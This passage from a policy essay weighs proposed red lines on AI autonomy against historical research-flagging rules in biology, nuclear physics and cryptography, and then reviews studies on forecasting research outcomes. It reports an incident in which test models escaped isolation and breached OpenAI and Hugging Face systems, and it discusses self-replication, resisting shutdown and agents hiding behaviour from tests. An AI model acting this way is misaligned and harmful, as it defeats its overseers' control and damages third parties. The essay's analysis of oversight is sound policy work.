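The paper's conclusion about benefits is hard to reconcile with its own analysis, in which agents become more helpful at each level of autonomy. A review of literature and marketing also can't show how much the risk rises from one level to the next, which a reviewer would want to know before refusing a project at the top level and approving one just below it.

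Where the line falls depends on which definition of full autonomy the reviewer uses. In the table, an agent is fully autonomous if it writes and runs new code. The definition given elsewhere requires it to write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints". A coding assistant that writes a ten-line script and runs it on an isolated machine meets the first definition but not the second. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of scales like this one, takes the narrower view. It states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, which would be false if running new code were enough.

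### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the most acute risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, so he would not restrict autonomy alone. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a limited personal assistant may be general and autonomous but not very capable. A system that only answers questions could be brilliant on every subject and still take no action. Full AGI, as Aguirre defines it, would combine all three at or above the level of top human experts.

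For systems with all three, Aguirre proposes strict liability, under which developers pay for harm even if nobody proves they were careless. Executives could face criminal charges in some cases. A developer could return to ordinary liability by presenting a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Judges could also order developers to stop work that endangers the public. Before developing the most capable systems, a company would need a licence based on quantitative safety guarantees, and limits on computation would serve as a backstop.

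Under this test, the same research can be harmless or dangerous depending on the model it starts from. A method for planning over longer periods would make a small model slightly more useful, but it would give a model that already matches experts in most subjects the property it was missing. Both projects would fall at the same level in Mitchell and colleagues' scheme, although the second is much more worrying.

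Aguirre's test is hard to apply because there is no agreed measure of "high" for any of the three properties. Aguirre also warns that pushing very hard on one property tends to increase the others, so a project meant only to make a model more general might also make it more autonomous.

### Replication and power-seeking

The red line on self-improvement that Clymer and colleagues cite comes from a 2024 meeting of scientists in Beijing, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* would let an AI system copy or improve itself only if people explicitly approve the step and help to carry it out. The rule on copying covers exact copies as well as new systems of similar or greater ability. Under a separate red line, no system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence".

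Copying is a fairly definite event, and testers can check whether an agent can move a model to another machine and start it there. Power is much vaguer. An agent that rents a second server to finish a job on time has gained resources, but people could disagree about whether the gain was undue. The rule on power also concerns what a system does, so nobody can break it until the system exists and has acted.

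The scientists nevertheless wanted to prohibit the development of AI that can replicate or seek power autonomously, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account of the meeting from the research organisation FAR.AI. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a later meeting in Venice, they added that developers must demonstrate to their national authorities that their systems will not cross red lines. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026), which covers a 2025 meeting in Athens, lists loss of control and autonomous control of critical infrastructure among seven areas for red lines, though the participants did not fully agree on the specific lines.

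### OpenAI's research categories

A company that wanted to obey such a line would have to measure autonomy, and OpenAI decided in 2025 that it was not ready to set a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks from its models, has "tracked" categories for capabilities that meet five conditions:

- There is a plausible path from the capability to severe harm.
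- Tests can measure the capability.
- The harm would be severe, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The harm was not already possible without advanced AI.
- The harm would be immediate, or nobody could feasibly remedy it.

If a model reaches the "Critical" level in a tracked category, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

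An earlier version of OpenAI's framework tracked "model autonomy" as a single category. In April 2025 OpenAI split it into three and continued to track only self-improvement. The other two became "research categories". One is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions that could cause severe harm, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. The other is autonomous replication and adaptation, which includes a model's ability to copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources. OpenAI said its accounts of how these abilities would lead to harm were not yet mature enough. More generally, it uses research categories for abilities that it can't yet measure rigorously, or that are dangerous mainly because they weaken other safeguards.

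A research category has no threshold that stops development. OpenAI promises to study the risk and develop better tests, and it plans to respond to replication by making it a tracked category. Long-range autonomy has a more immediate effect when a model is already at a high level in a tracked category, because OpenAI must then also report on safeguards against the model causing harm on its own.

This caution is reasonable because a threshold that nobody can measure would be arbitrary. But it makes the rules weakest in the areas the company understands least. OpenAI also allows its staff to argue that a model is safe because it can't carry out tasks autonomously, and that argument depends on the same immature measurements.

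The Preparedness Framework remained in use in 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) called it "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies parts of the Preparedness Framework to new legal requirements, includes loss of control among the risks it covers. In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI was still applying the framework's thresholds on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* rated the Astra model Critical for cybersecurity, a rating the company had never given a model before.

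### Would these lines have flagged today's coding agents?

By late 2026, agents that finish a day or more of software work are in common use. Suppose a reviewer had received a proposal in early 2025 for the research behind them. The developers would start with a general-purpose language model, let it write and run programs for hours at a time, and reward it when the finished software passed its tests.

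| Line | Would it have flagged the proposal? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capable long-term planners | Not by the definition, but perhaps by the control on resources | A day of programming is far short of outplanning people over long periods, but a leading developer has very large resources |
| Full autonomy | Yes, if running new code is enough | The agent would write and run its own programs |
| Autonomy, generality and intelligence together | Probably for close supervision | The model is general and the project makes it more autonomous, but it is still below top experts in many subjects |
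| Replication and power-seeking | No | The project aims at neither |
| Long-range autonomy as a research category | For further study, plus a report on safeguards if the model was already at a high level in a tracked category | The category has no threshold that stops development |

A flag that stopped work on these agents would have been a false positive if they are simply useful tools, but a warning that companies ignored if they are an early stage of something dangerous. The best evidence that they are dangerous is an incident at OpenAI in 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity tests of models with reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI was not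 monitoring the model that escaped. Constantin reports that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

On one reading of the incident, Cohen and colleagues' line would have produced a false positive, because a control on resources would have stopped useful work over a danger that only much stronger agents pose. OpenAI's account doesn't establish that its models were trying to protect a future reward. On the other reading, the incident is a small version of the problem Cohen and colleagues described, because the testers learned what the models would do with a real opportunity only when the models got one. But the test did reveal the behaviour, and Cohen and colleagues would not expect a test to do that with a sufficiently capable agent. They could reply that a more capable agent would have waited for a better moment. That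 reply is consistent with their theory, but it also means that no reassuring test result could count against the theory.

Mitchell and colleagues' line would have produced the most false positives, because almost every coding agent runs code it has written, including agents confined to an isolated machine. They also gave the most accurate warning, that agents able to run new code could cause breaches their developers did not foresee, and the company they worked for suffered such a breach. Still, their security argument supports better isolation at least as well as it supports a ban on the research.

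A flag under Aguirre's test might have required a harmless project to do little more than prepare a safety case. If a company's agents later did damage, strict liability would make the company pay even if no one proved it was careless. That could have changed OpenAI's decision about monitoring, because a company that expects to pay for every breach has a stronger reason to accept the extra computation monitoring requires. The system OpenAI has since introduced uses roughly 20 percent more computation and is designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity.

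The Beijing red lines would not have flagged the proposal. Breaking into another company's systems arguably does "unduly increase" an agent's power, but a reviewer would have recognised this only after the break-in. A stricter version that flagged any agent able to gain access to new systems would have caught the project, but it would also have flagged most useful agents.

OpenAI's research category comes closest to an ignored warning, because its definition of long-range autonomy uses a cyberattack as its example. In the company's defence, it had promised to study the risk and, for models at a high level in a tracked category, to report on safeguards against the model causing harm on its own, but neither promise required it to stop the work.

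### Could researchers build AI that does not act?

A ban on autonomous agents would give up fewer benefits if other systems could do the same work. Aguirre proposes "Tool AI", which includes narrow systems, passive "oracles" that only answer questions, and larger systems made of parts that people can monitor. For example, an oracle could find a software bug and write a fix, and a programmer would decide whether to install it.

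Where a tool does act independently, Aguirre wants a guarantee that consists of a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. The strongest reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the system down. In 2025 such proofs worked for short programs and simple properties, though Aguirre expected AI to make much longer proofs possible.

A passive system may not stay passive, because someone can ask an oracle what to do next, carry out the answer automatically, report the result and ask again. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate a multi-step agent with a loop of two lines of code. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody could easily turn into an agent. One suggestion is to train models with little ability to plan. Another is to design oracles that avoid questions about what action to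 take, but these might be of limited use to a programmer who wants to know how to fix a bug.

### Research or deployment?

A more basic objection is that autonomy depends on how people use a model. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a deliberate design decision, separate from the model's capability and the environment it works in. Its five levels describe the user's role as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A company could set up a coding agent to wait for an approver before it changes anything, then let the same agent work overnight while the user only observes.

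Feng and colleagues suggest certificates that state how autonomously an agent may behave. A research proposal may not specify any such level, so on this view autonomy should be assessed in the agent itself rather than at the research stage. An agent's level also depends on the scale used. *Defining AI Agents* distinguishes scales based on the agent's performance, the agent's role and the user's role, so the same agent could rank high on one and low on another.

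Training largely determines what an agent can do with the freedom a company gives it, although the objection is right that restricting research can't control how much freedom that is. A model that loses track of its task after ten minutes is unlikely to carry out a cyberattack overnight, whatever permissions it has. Research that extends those ten minutes to a day is therefore relevant even if nobody has decided how to use the result.

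Drawing the line at deployment can also be too late. OpenAI's models broke out during internal tests, so certifying products sold to customers would not have prevented the breach. For agents that keep learning while they work, training and deployment may not be separate stages. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) describes an agent that works out a plan slowly, then updates itself so that it can do similar tasks without planning.

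A reviewer can ask how the developers will contain the agent during training and testing without predicting how autonomous it will become. The proposal can state which machines the agent will be able to reach, who will monitor it and what will shut it down. At OpenAI, a reviewer who asked about monitoring would have learned before the tests began that nobody had planned to watch the model.

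## What happened when other sciences flagged research in advance?

Biologists faced a similar question about containment in the early 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people, but nobody had evidence either way.

### Asilomar and recombinant DNA

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The following February, about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and replaced most of the pause with containment rules that became stricter with the risk. Riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not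 survive outside them. A few, such as cloning DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, stayed off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these rules into guidelines for its grant holders in 1976.

Nobody counted the projects that scientists postponed, but some of the false positives are well known. A Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene had to take its work to a British military laboratory because human DNA was in a high-risk category, and the attempt failed. Scientists working with the company Genentech built the gene from chemicals instead, and could make the same hormone in an ordinary laboratory because the strict rules did not apply to synthetic DNA.

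NIH also tested the fear directly. In a maximum-containment laboratory, its scientists put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and tried to infect mice with them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1979 and by the early 1980s had exempted most experiments. Berg wrote in 2008 that researchers had since done countless experiments with recombinant DNA without a reported incident.

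The agenda at Asilomar did not include deliberate misuse. The Soviet Union was then setting up a secret biological weapons programme that later used genetic engineering, and a voluntary agreement among scientists could not have stopped it.

NIH is still adjusting the guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a replacement that would cover all biohazards while cutting paperwork for low-risk research.

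### The mousepox experiment

In 2001 a team in Canberra reported an experiment that ordinary safety review had approved. The researchers wanted to control mouse plagues with a virus that would make mice infertile. To strengthen the immune response, they added the gene for interleukin-4, a mouse immune-signalling protein, to mousepox, a virus that does not infect people. The modified virus shut down part of the animals' defences. It killed mice from a strain that naturally resists mousepox, and many that the team had vaccinated.

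People worried that someone could do the same to smallpox. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditor, cites a source that raised the possibility of terrorists making vaccine-resistant smallpox.

The result surprised the team, but two other Australian virologists, Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs, argued that same year that it was predictable from earlier experiments with a related virus. If they were right, a reviewer who knew that literature could have flagged the proposal. But the usual checks covered staff safety and animal treatment, so no reviewer had been asked to look for this kind of danger.

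A committee of the US National Academies, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, tried to fill the gap in 2004. It listed seven "experiments of concern" that should have expert review before they began. These were experiments that would:

- show how to make a vaccine ineffective
- make a germ resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs
- make a germ more virulent, or a harmless one virulent
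- make a germ easier to transmit
- change which species it can infect
- help it escape diagnosis or detection
- enable someone to turn a germ or toxin into a weapon

The mousepox study fits the first entry. But when the US government adopted a similar list in 2012, it limited the policy to 15 germs and toxins. Mousepox was not one of them, so the policy would not have covered the experiment that did much to prompt it.

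### Five American rules

The United States has used five rules for flagging dangerous pathogen research, beginning with the 2012 policy. The later rules mostly concerned gain-of-function research.

| Rule | Work it covered | Projects flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 dual-use policy | Any of 15 listed germs and toxins, if the work could have one of seven effects | No regular public count |
| 2014 funding pause | Work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread in mammals | 21 |
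| 2017 framework | Work expected to create, transfer or use a likely pandemic germ that people had enhanced | 4 |
| 2025 executive order | Any germ or toxin, if the work sought or achieved one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society | 40 at first |
| 2026 policy | The same, plus work with a "substantial risk" of such an outcome | No figures yet |

The government issued the first of these after two teams experimented with H5N1 bird flu, which rarely infects people but often kills those it infects. Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* describes how both teams used NIH money to produce versions that spread through the air between ferrets. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team combined a mutated H5N1 protein with genes from the 2009 pandemic flu. Ron Fouchier's team passed a modified virus from ferret to ferret until it adapted, which took as few as five additional mutations.

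The Fink committee's list had included making a germ easier to transmit for years, but nobody had to apply it before paying for a study. The argument began when the work was finished and the only decision left was whether to publish. Both papers appeared in 2012 and gave other scientists what the virologist Ralph Baric calls a published template for making flu spread better between ferrets, although the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air did not die.

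### The 2014 pause

In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the U.S. Government stopped new funding for work that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make three kinds of virus more dangerous. NIH initially identified 18 projects that might fit this description, according to a question-and-answer sheet from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office. Discover gives the total as 21.

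Some of the orders to stop were hard to explain. The flu researcher Stacey Schultz-Cherry told a government advisory board that hers covered surveillance of flu viruses already in circulation (KCUR, 2014). An official said that waivers were possible. By the end of 2017, NIH had made exceptions for ten of the 21 projects, five on flu and five on MERS, according to its then director, Francis Collins.

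If all ten were false positives, the pause wrongly stopped almost half of the projects it covered. That estimate is probably too high, because the rules also allowed exceptions for urgent public health work, which can still be dangerous.

The best-known possible false negative is a set of experiments that NIH supported at the Wuhan Institute of Virology through a grant to the organisation EcoHealth Alliance. U.S. Right to Know, which campaigns on the subject, describes the review in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*. In a May 2016 progress report, EcoHealth disclosed that its Chinese partners had already built hybrid viruses resembling SARS. It proposed infecting cells and animals with them. NIH managers sent the plan to an internal committee, which let it proceed.

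Whether this was a miss depends on what a reviewer should reasonably have anticipated. It was late, because the hybrids already existed when the managers asked. GAO found no source that had identified an outbreak definitively caused by gain-of-function research of this kind, though one of the eight experts it interviewed believed "beyond a reasonable doubt" that such research caused the COVID-19 pandemic.

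### Four projects under the 2017 framework

When the pause ended, the health department set up a panel to review risky projects before funding. The rule applied to enhanced pandemic germs and, as ASPR's *Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight Framework* explains, excluded natural ones "regardless of their pandemic potential". A scientist could therefore collect a dangerous virus from a bat and grow it without the panel's review.

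The panel reviewed four projects in total under the P3CO framework. Two of them had already been caught by the 2014 pause, according to ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, so only two were newly identified. GAO reports that three of the four went ahead after changes and the fourth received no funding. Britschgi writes in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (2025) that the panel let almost everything through unmodified, which is hard to reconcile with GAO's account.

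For comparison, NIH told GAO that it supported 200 to 300 projects a year on the germs and toxins covered by the dual-use policies. Many of these could never have qualified. Anthrax, for example, does not spread from person to person. The panel's four cases therefore don't give a detection rate, and they are compatible with two very different explanations.

The first explanation is that such research is rare. The virologist Michael Imperiale told Undark that there have been "very, very few examples" of studies that might create an enhanced pandemic germ. The second is that NIH decided which projects to refer and didn't send the panel the cases it should have. Critics make this complaint about the Wuhan work in particular, which Britschgi says should have gone to the panel after 2017 but never did. In 2023 GAO recommended standard terms for deciding which proposals qualify, but the department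 had not adopted them by December 2025.

Flagging also delayed researchers whose work did not turn out to be dangerous. Felicia Goodrum, a virologist, told Undark that colleagues had to stop for up to six months while reviewers assessed the risk, a long time for a student trying to finish a doctorate.

In May 2024 the White House announced wider rules, though University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) notes that they were narrower than an earlier proposal. The rules had little time to work before President Trump signed an executive order on dangerous gain-of-function research a year later. That order superseded NIH's use of the 2024 policy, according to a memo from the agency (2026).

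### The projects flagged in 2025

The order's seven outcomes closely resemble the seven effects in the 2012 policy, but they apply to every germ instead of 15. In June 2025, NIH told its grant holders that it would end funding for such work in certain countries and suspend it elsewhere. In July it suspended 40 projects.

Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for better treatment of tuberculosis, counted at least 22 suspended awards for research on the disease. NIH had flagged twelve of them because the work might make the bacterium resist drugs or evade detection. Most used standard techniques to find the genes behind resistance that already exists in patients. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can usually cure it, so an escape would be unlikely to start an epidemic. *Science* (2026) reported that NIH had also stopped antibody studies that used no live pathogens.

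NIH staff had tried to leave some of these out. Treatment Action Group cites a *Washington Post* report that the agency's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that reviewers had judged safe. *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, an NIH statement reposted by OncoDaily, says staff were supposed to name every project that could meet the definition but "inappropriately" decided which ones did. A search for possible cases should produce many false positives, which is acceptable if someone then reviews them quickly, but these projects stayed suspended for more than a year.

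Critics on the other side thought the list had missed the most dangerous research. Hardly any of the 40 projects involved viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist and fierce opponent of gain-of-function research, told Britschgi that officials in charge of virology had failed to report their projects, and that dozens of studies on SARS, MERS and bird flu should have been listed. Ebright's standard is stricter than many virologists would accept, so the number of missed projects is uncertain. But broadening the definition did not ensure that officials would report the riskiest projects.

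### The policy in force in 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) came out on 20 July and describes itself as a shift from lists to risk. It bans federal funding for research with a biological agent if two conditions hold. First, the research seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, most of which match the Fink committee's list. Two that do not match are making a population more susceptible to the agent and creating or reviving an eradicated or extinct one. Second, the research could cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that overwhelms the health system.

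If an outcome is only a possibility, the project counts as potential gain-of-function research, and an outside body must review it before any funding. "Potential" means experts would expect the outcome "with a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy gives no figure for "non-trivial" or "substantial". If experts put the chance at 5 percent, one reviewer might send the project for outside review while another might ban it.

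A tuberculosis study that selects for drug resistance meets the first condition almost by definition, since resistance to treatment is one of the seven outcomes. Whether it is banned then depends on the second condition, what a resistant strain could do to society, and two careful reviewers might disagree about that. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter controls, told *Science* that the policy could prove either too permissive or too restrictive.

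The new policy corrects several earlier weaknesses. Funding agencies no longer make the final decision on which of their own projects are potentially dangerous. The outside body may audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work is not covered, so it has some chance of finding those that are wrong. Scientists who find that their project may be producing a banned outcome must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise or report such an outcome, they can lose federal funding for up to five years.

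That penalty may deter harmless work too, because a cautious scientist will avoid anything the rule might cover. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology objects that the broad categories would weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks. A narrow ban is also technically difficult, because scientists use the same methods to add abilities to pathogens and to remove them, often in the same study. Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape*, identified about 7,000 papers on these two kinds of work, of which about 24 percent were related to vaccine development.

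The policy's effects are not yet known. Agencies had until mid-November to publish their own guidance, and NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the projects flagged in 2025 on hold until its rules and the review body are in place.

### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* called for a halt to work on mirror bacteria, which nobody had yet built. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and every known organism uses the same forms. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite ones. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. The scientists feared that it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

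Kate Adamala, the paper's lead author, had worked towards a mirror cell but gave it up. She and her co-authors thought building a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. They wanted funders to refuse any project with that goal but keep supporting work on single mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

This test depends on a project's aim, which a reviewer can read in the proposal. It stopped few projects because few people were trying to make a mirror organism. It is less clear how the test applies to work on the equipment a cell needs, such as a mirror ribosome, the machine that builds proteins. A chemist could want one to make drugs, and someone else could later use it as a step towards a mirror organism.

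In 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror organisms. The US policy of 2026 went further and barred federal agencies from funding such work, because it counts creating mirror organisms as a way of making an agent more harmful. No government had passed a law against the research by September, according to *Science*, and some scientists still considered a ban premature. It may take many years to find out whether the flag was right, and perhaps that will never be possible if everyone respects it.

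### The graphite measurements

In 1940, Leo Szilard persuaded a reluctant Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement of how readily graphite absorbs neutrons. A nuclear reactor needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing too many, and Fermi and his colleagues at Columbia University in New York had found that very pure graphite would work. Szilard had been asking physicists to keep such results from Germany.

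In Heidelberg, Walther Bothe made a similar measurement with less pure graphite and concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce. The American figure might have alerted Bothe to the mistake. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, since some German scientists suspected impurities and the army may have rejected pure graphite because of its cost.

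The physicists had no written test at first, and they were inconsistent. Louis Turner at Princeton held back a paper suggesting that ordinary uranium could be turned into a new nuclear fuel. A few weeks later, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson published their discovery of element 93, an important step toward that fuel, and British scientists protested. A committee under Gregory Breit then arranged with journals to hold back papers on fission. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, and told Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb.

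### Secret from creation

After World War II, Congress replaced voluntary secrecy with a legal requirement. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about making nuclear weapons or producing their fuel secret as soon as anyone had it, without any review, unless the government decided otherwise. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

Because the rule flags everything in its subject, it has few false negatives in theory but many false positives. The original version also covered nuclear power, which Congress opened to private companies in 1954. Officials have since released large amounts of information about reactors and fusion.

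Some of the secrets leaked, and spies helped the Soviet Union build the bomb it tested in 1949. Between 1964 and 1967, an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and they produced a credible design. But building it would have required plutonium or enriched uranium, which they could not have got from public sources. Control of those materials has probably done more than secrecy to limit the number of nuclear states.

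### Review of cryptography papers

In the late 1970s, academics began publishing strong encryption methods, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes, worried that other governments would use them. In 1981, a study group of academics, in which the NSA took part, recommended a voluntary system that would let authors send the agency their papers before publication. The agency could ask them to make changes or not to publish, but could not require either. One member of the group, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented.

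The NSA objected to only a small proportion of the papers it saw, but the system could not resolve serious disagreements. In 1989 Xerox sent the agency a paper by Ralph Merkle on fast encryption software, and the agency asked Xerox not to publish it. Someone passed a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online.

Secrecy did not stop the spread of public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a key. Mathematicians at Britain's signals intelligence agency worked it out between 1970 and 1974 and kept it secret until 1997, but American academics found it independently and published it from 1976 onwards. It now protects most online payments. The United States continued to restrict exports of encryption software, but dropped most of the limits by 2000 as internet commerce grew and lawsuits challenged them.

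### What carries over to AI

American biologists who want to work with the most dangerous germs need a registered laboratory, and inspectors know what to look for. The nearest equivalent in AI is a large cluster of chips, and in that respect AI is a little like nuclear weapons. But according to the analysis Scher cites, many useful algorithms can be developed with only a few chips, which makes AI much closer to cryptography. Once a method is public, a competent programmer can copy it with almost no time or money.

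The 2026 pathogen policy also relies on a gap between design and construction that AI lacks. Scientists may still use federal money to design a new virus on a computer, because the ban doesn't apply until somebody proposes to make the virus. A new AI training method is usable as soon as its code is finished.

Dangerous objects are also harder to list in AI. Someone can name 15 germs, even if they are the wrong ones, but the same optimiser can train a medical model or an agent that breaks into networks. A broad rule against anything that could make a model harder to control would flag a good deal of safety research, including Hubinger and colleagues' backdoor study, much as the 2025 order flagged tuberculosis research. If the companies doing the riskiest work also had to report it, they would have the same opportunity to leave it out as NIH's virology officials had.

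Circumstances were unusually favourable for stopping mirror life research early, so it is a weaker precedent for AI than it may seem. The scientists could identify one specific thing to avoid making, no company depended on it, and safer work offered most of the expected benefits. Recursive self-improvement has none of these advantages, since companies are already pursuing it and nobody agrees on where it begins. A ban would have a better chance if it covered something narrower and further off that had no customers yet.

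Asilomar's method of relaxing its rules would transfer to AI more easily. NIH ran a feared experiment under the strictest containment and used the result to decide whether the restriction was necessary. An AI regulator could likewise test a flagged training method on an isolated machine. A finding of no harm would be less conclusive than it was for bacteria, because a method that is harmless in a small model may be harmful in a larger one.

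Of the rules for biological research, the duty to stop and report within 24 hours may be the most useful for AI, because it does not require prediction. It would have applied to the mousepox team on the day their vaccinated mice began to die. For such a duty to work in AI, developers would need to monitor their models, because a model that has left its test environment may be harder to notice than a dead mouse.

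## How well can researchers and reviewers foresee what a project will find?

Scientists can stop and report a dangerous result they didn't predict, but any test applied before the results exist requires a forecast. A reviewer may have to predict what a particular experiment will find, or only recognise that a class of results would be dangerous if they occurred. Someone who is bad at predicting results can still be good at recognising which ones would be dangerous. A virologist might never have guessed that the modified mousepox virus would kill vaccinated mice, but would have known that a virus able to do so was a threat. Most experiments on foresight so far have tested prediction.

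### Picking the better of two ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked people and language models to predict which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. Both ideas in each pair had the same goal, such as jailbreaking a chatbot. The ideas came from published papers, so the results were known, but the researchers left them out of the descriptions they provided.

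Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers who work on language models, five for each of five topics, and gave them 45 pairs in total. About two thirds had published on their assigned topic, and they typically spent nine minutes on a pair. The majority vote of the five was right for 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9 percent, about the same as chance. The top scorers on each topic together got 60.0 percent right, but they were chosen by their scores on the same pairs, so this figure may overstate their skill.

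The experts agreed with the majority vote 75.1 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence of shared insight than it sounds, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. Five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority about 69 percent of the time.

Wen and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 to make these predictions, using the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs, and let it search for related papers. It got 29 of the 45 pairs right, or 64.4 percent. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, so this comparison doesn't prove that the experts were guessing or that the system is better than they are. There is much stronger evidence that the system has some skill, since it was right on 77.0 percent of all 1,585 test pairs, with a margin of about two points. It was also right on 63.6 percent of 33 pairs built from unpublished ideas,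 though that sample is even smaller than the 45 pairs the experts judged.

The score expected from chance is harder to define for the models than for the experts. Wen and colleagues asked each model about every pair of ideas twice, with the order switched, and marked it wrong if its answer changed. A model that picked at random would be right both times for only a quarter of the pairs. GPT-4.1 scored just over 50 percent before its special training, so it may have had some predictive ability. But a consistent preference unrelated to the results, such as for longer descriptions, would give about the same score.

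A reviewer's job could be easier than this task because Wen and colleagues describe the 45 pairs as challenging, published papers rarely include obviously hopeless ideas, and reviewers usually have longer than nine minutes. It could also be harder, because nobody gives a reviewer two possible outcomes and asks which one is correct.

### Later experiments on prediction

Newer models have some skill at predicting research results even without special training. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026), two models picked the better of two machine-learning solutions in 61.5 and 58.8 percent of 18,438 comparisons. A rule that always favoured the more complicated solution was right in 50.8 percent. Training on past results helps a lot. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026),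 a small model trained this way reached 77.1 percent accuracy, against 61.1 percent for GPT-5 without such training.

A reviewer worried about danger also needs to know how large an effect will be. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had AI models propose 288 changes to programs for tasks such as identifying dog breeds, half meant to improve the program's score and half to worsen it. Five leading models predicted each new score before anyone ran the experiment.

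The best of the five models, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction of the change correctly 82 percent of the time. It was less good at predicting the size. Its predictions accounted for 49 percent of the variation in the actual changes (an R² of 0.49), and R² ranged from 0.94 on detecting toxic comments to 0.39 on dog breeds. All five models underestimated large changes. When a change was two standard deviations above zero, Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2 standard deviations.

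Better calibration wouldn't stop a forecaster from understating extreme results. Suppose a forecaster's predictions are right on average but leave out some of what determines the result. The best-fitting line of predictions plotted against outcomes then has a slope equal to R², which is always below 1. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with an R² of 0.49 would have predicted a change of about 1, not 1.2, so Opus 5.5's prediction was if anything slightly too large. Moderate forecasts are fine for choosing which experiments to run, but they are a problem for anyone trying to catch the rare extreme result.

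Running experiments helps researchers foresee what a project will find more than thinking about the experiments does. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had 24 human experts and 20 AI models work on AI research problems by designing one experiment after another, while a separate AI wrote all the code. Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computation as the best expert on each problem to reach a comparable score, although the uncertainty is wide (a factor of 1.15 to 4.37). Researchers who work this way change course after every result, so the proposal a reviewer approves may describe only the project's first few experiments.

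### Do experts know when they can predict?

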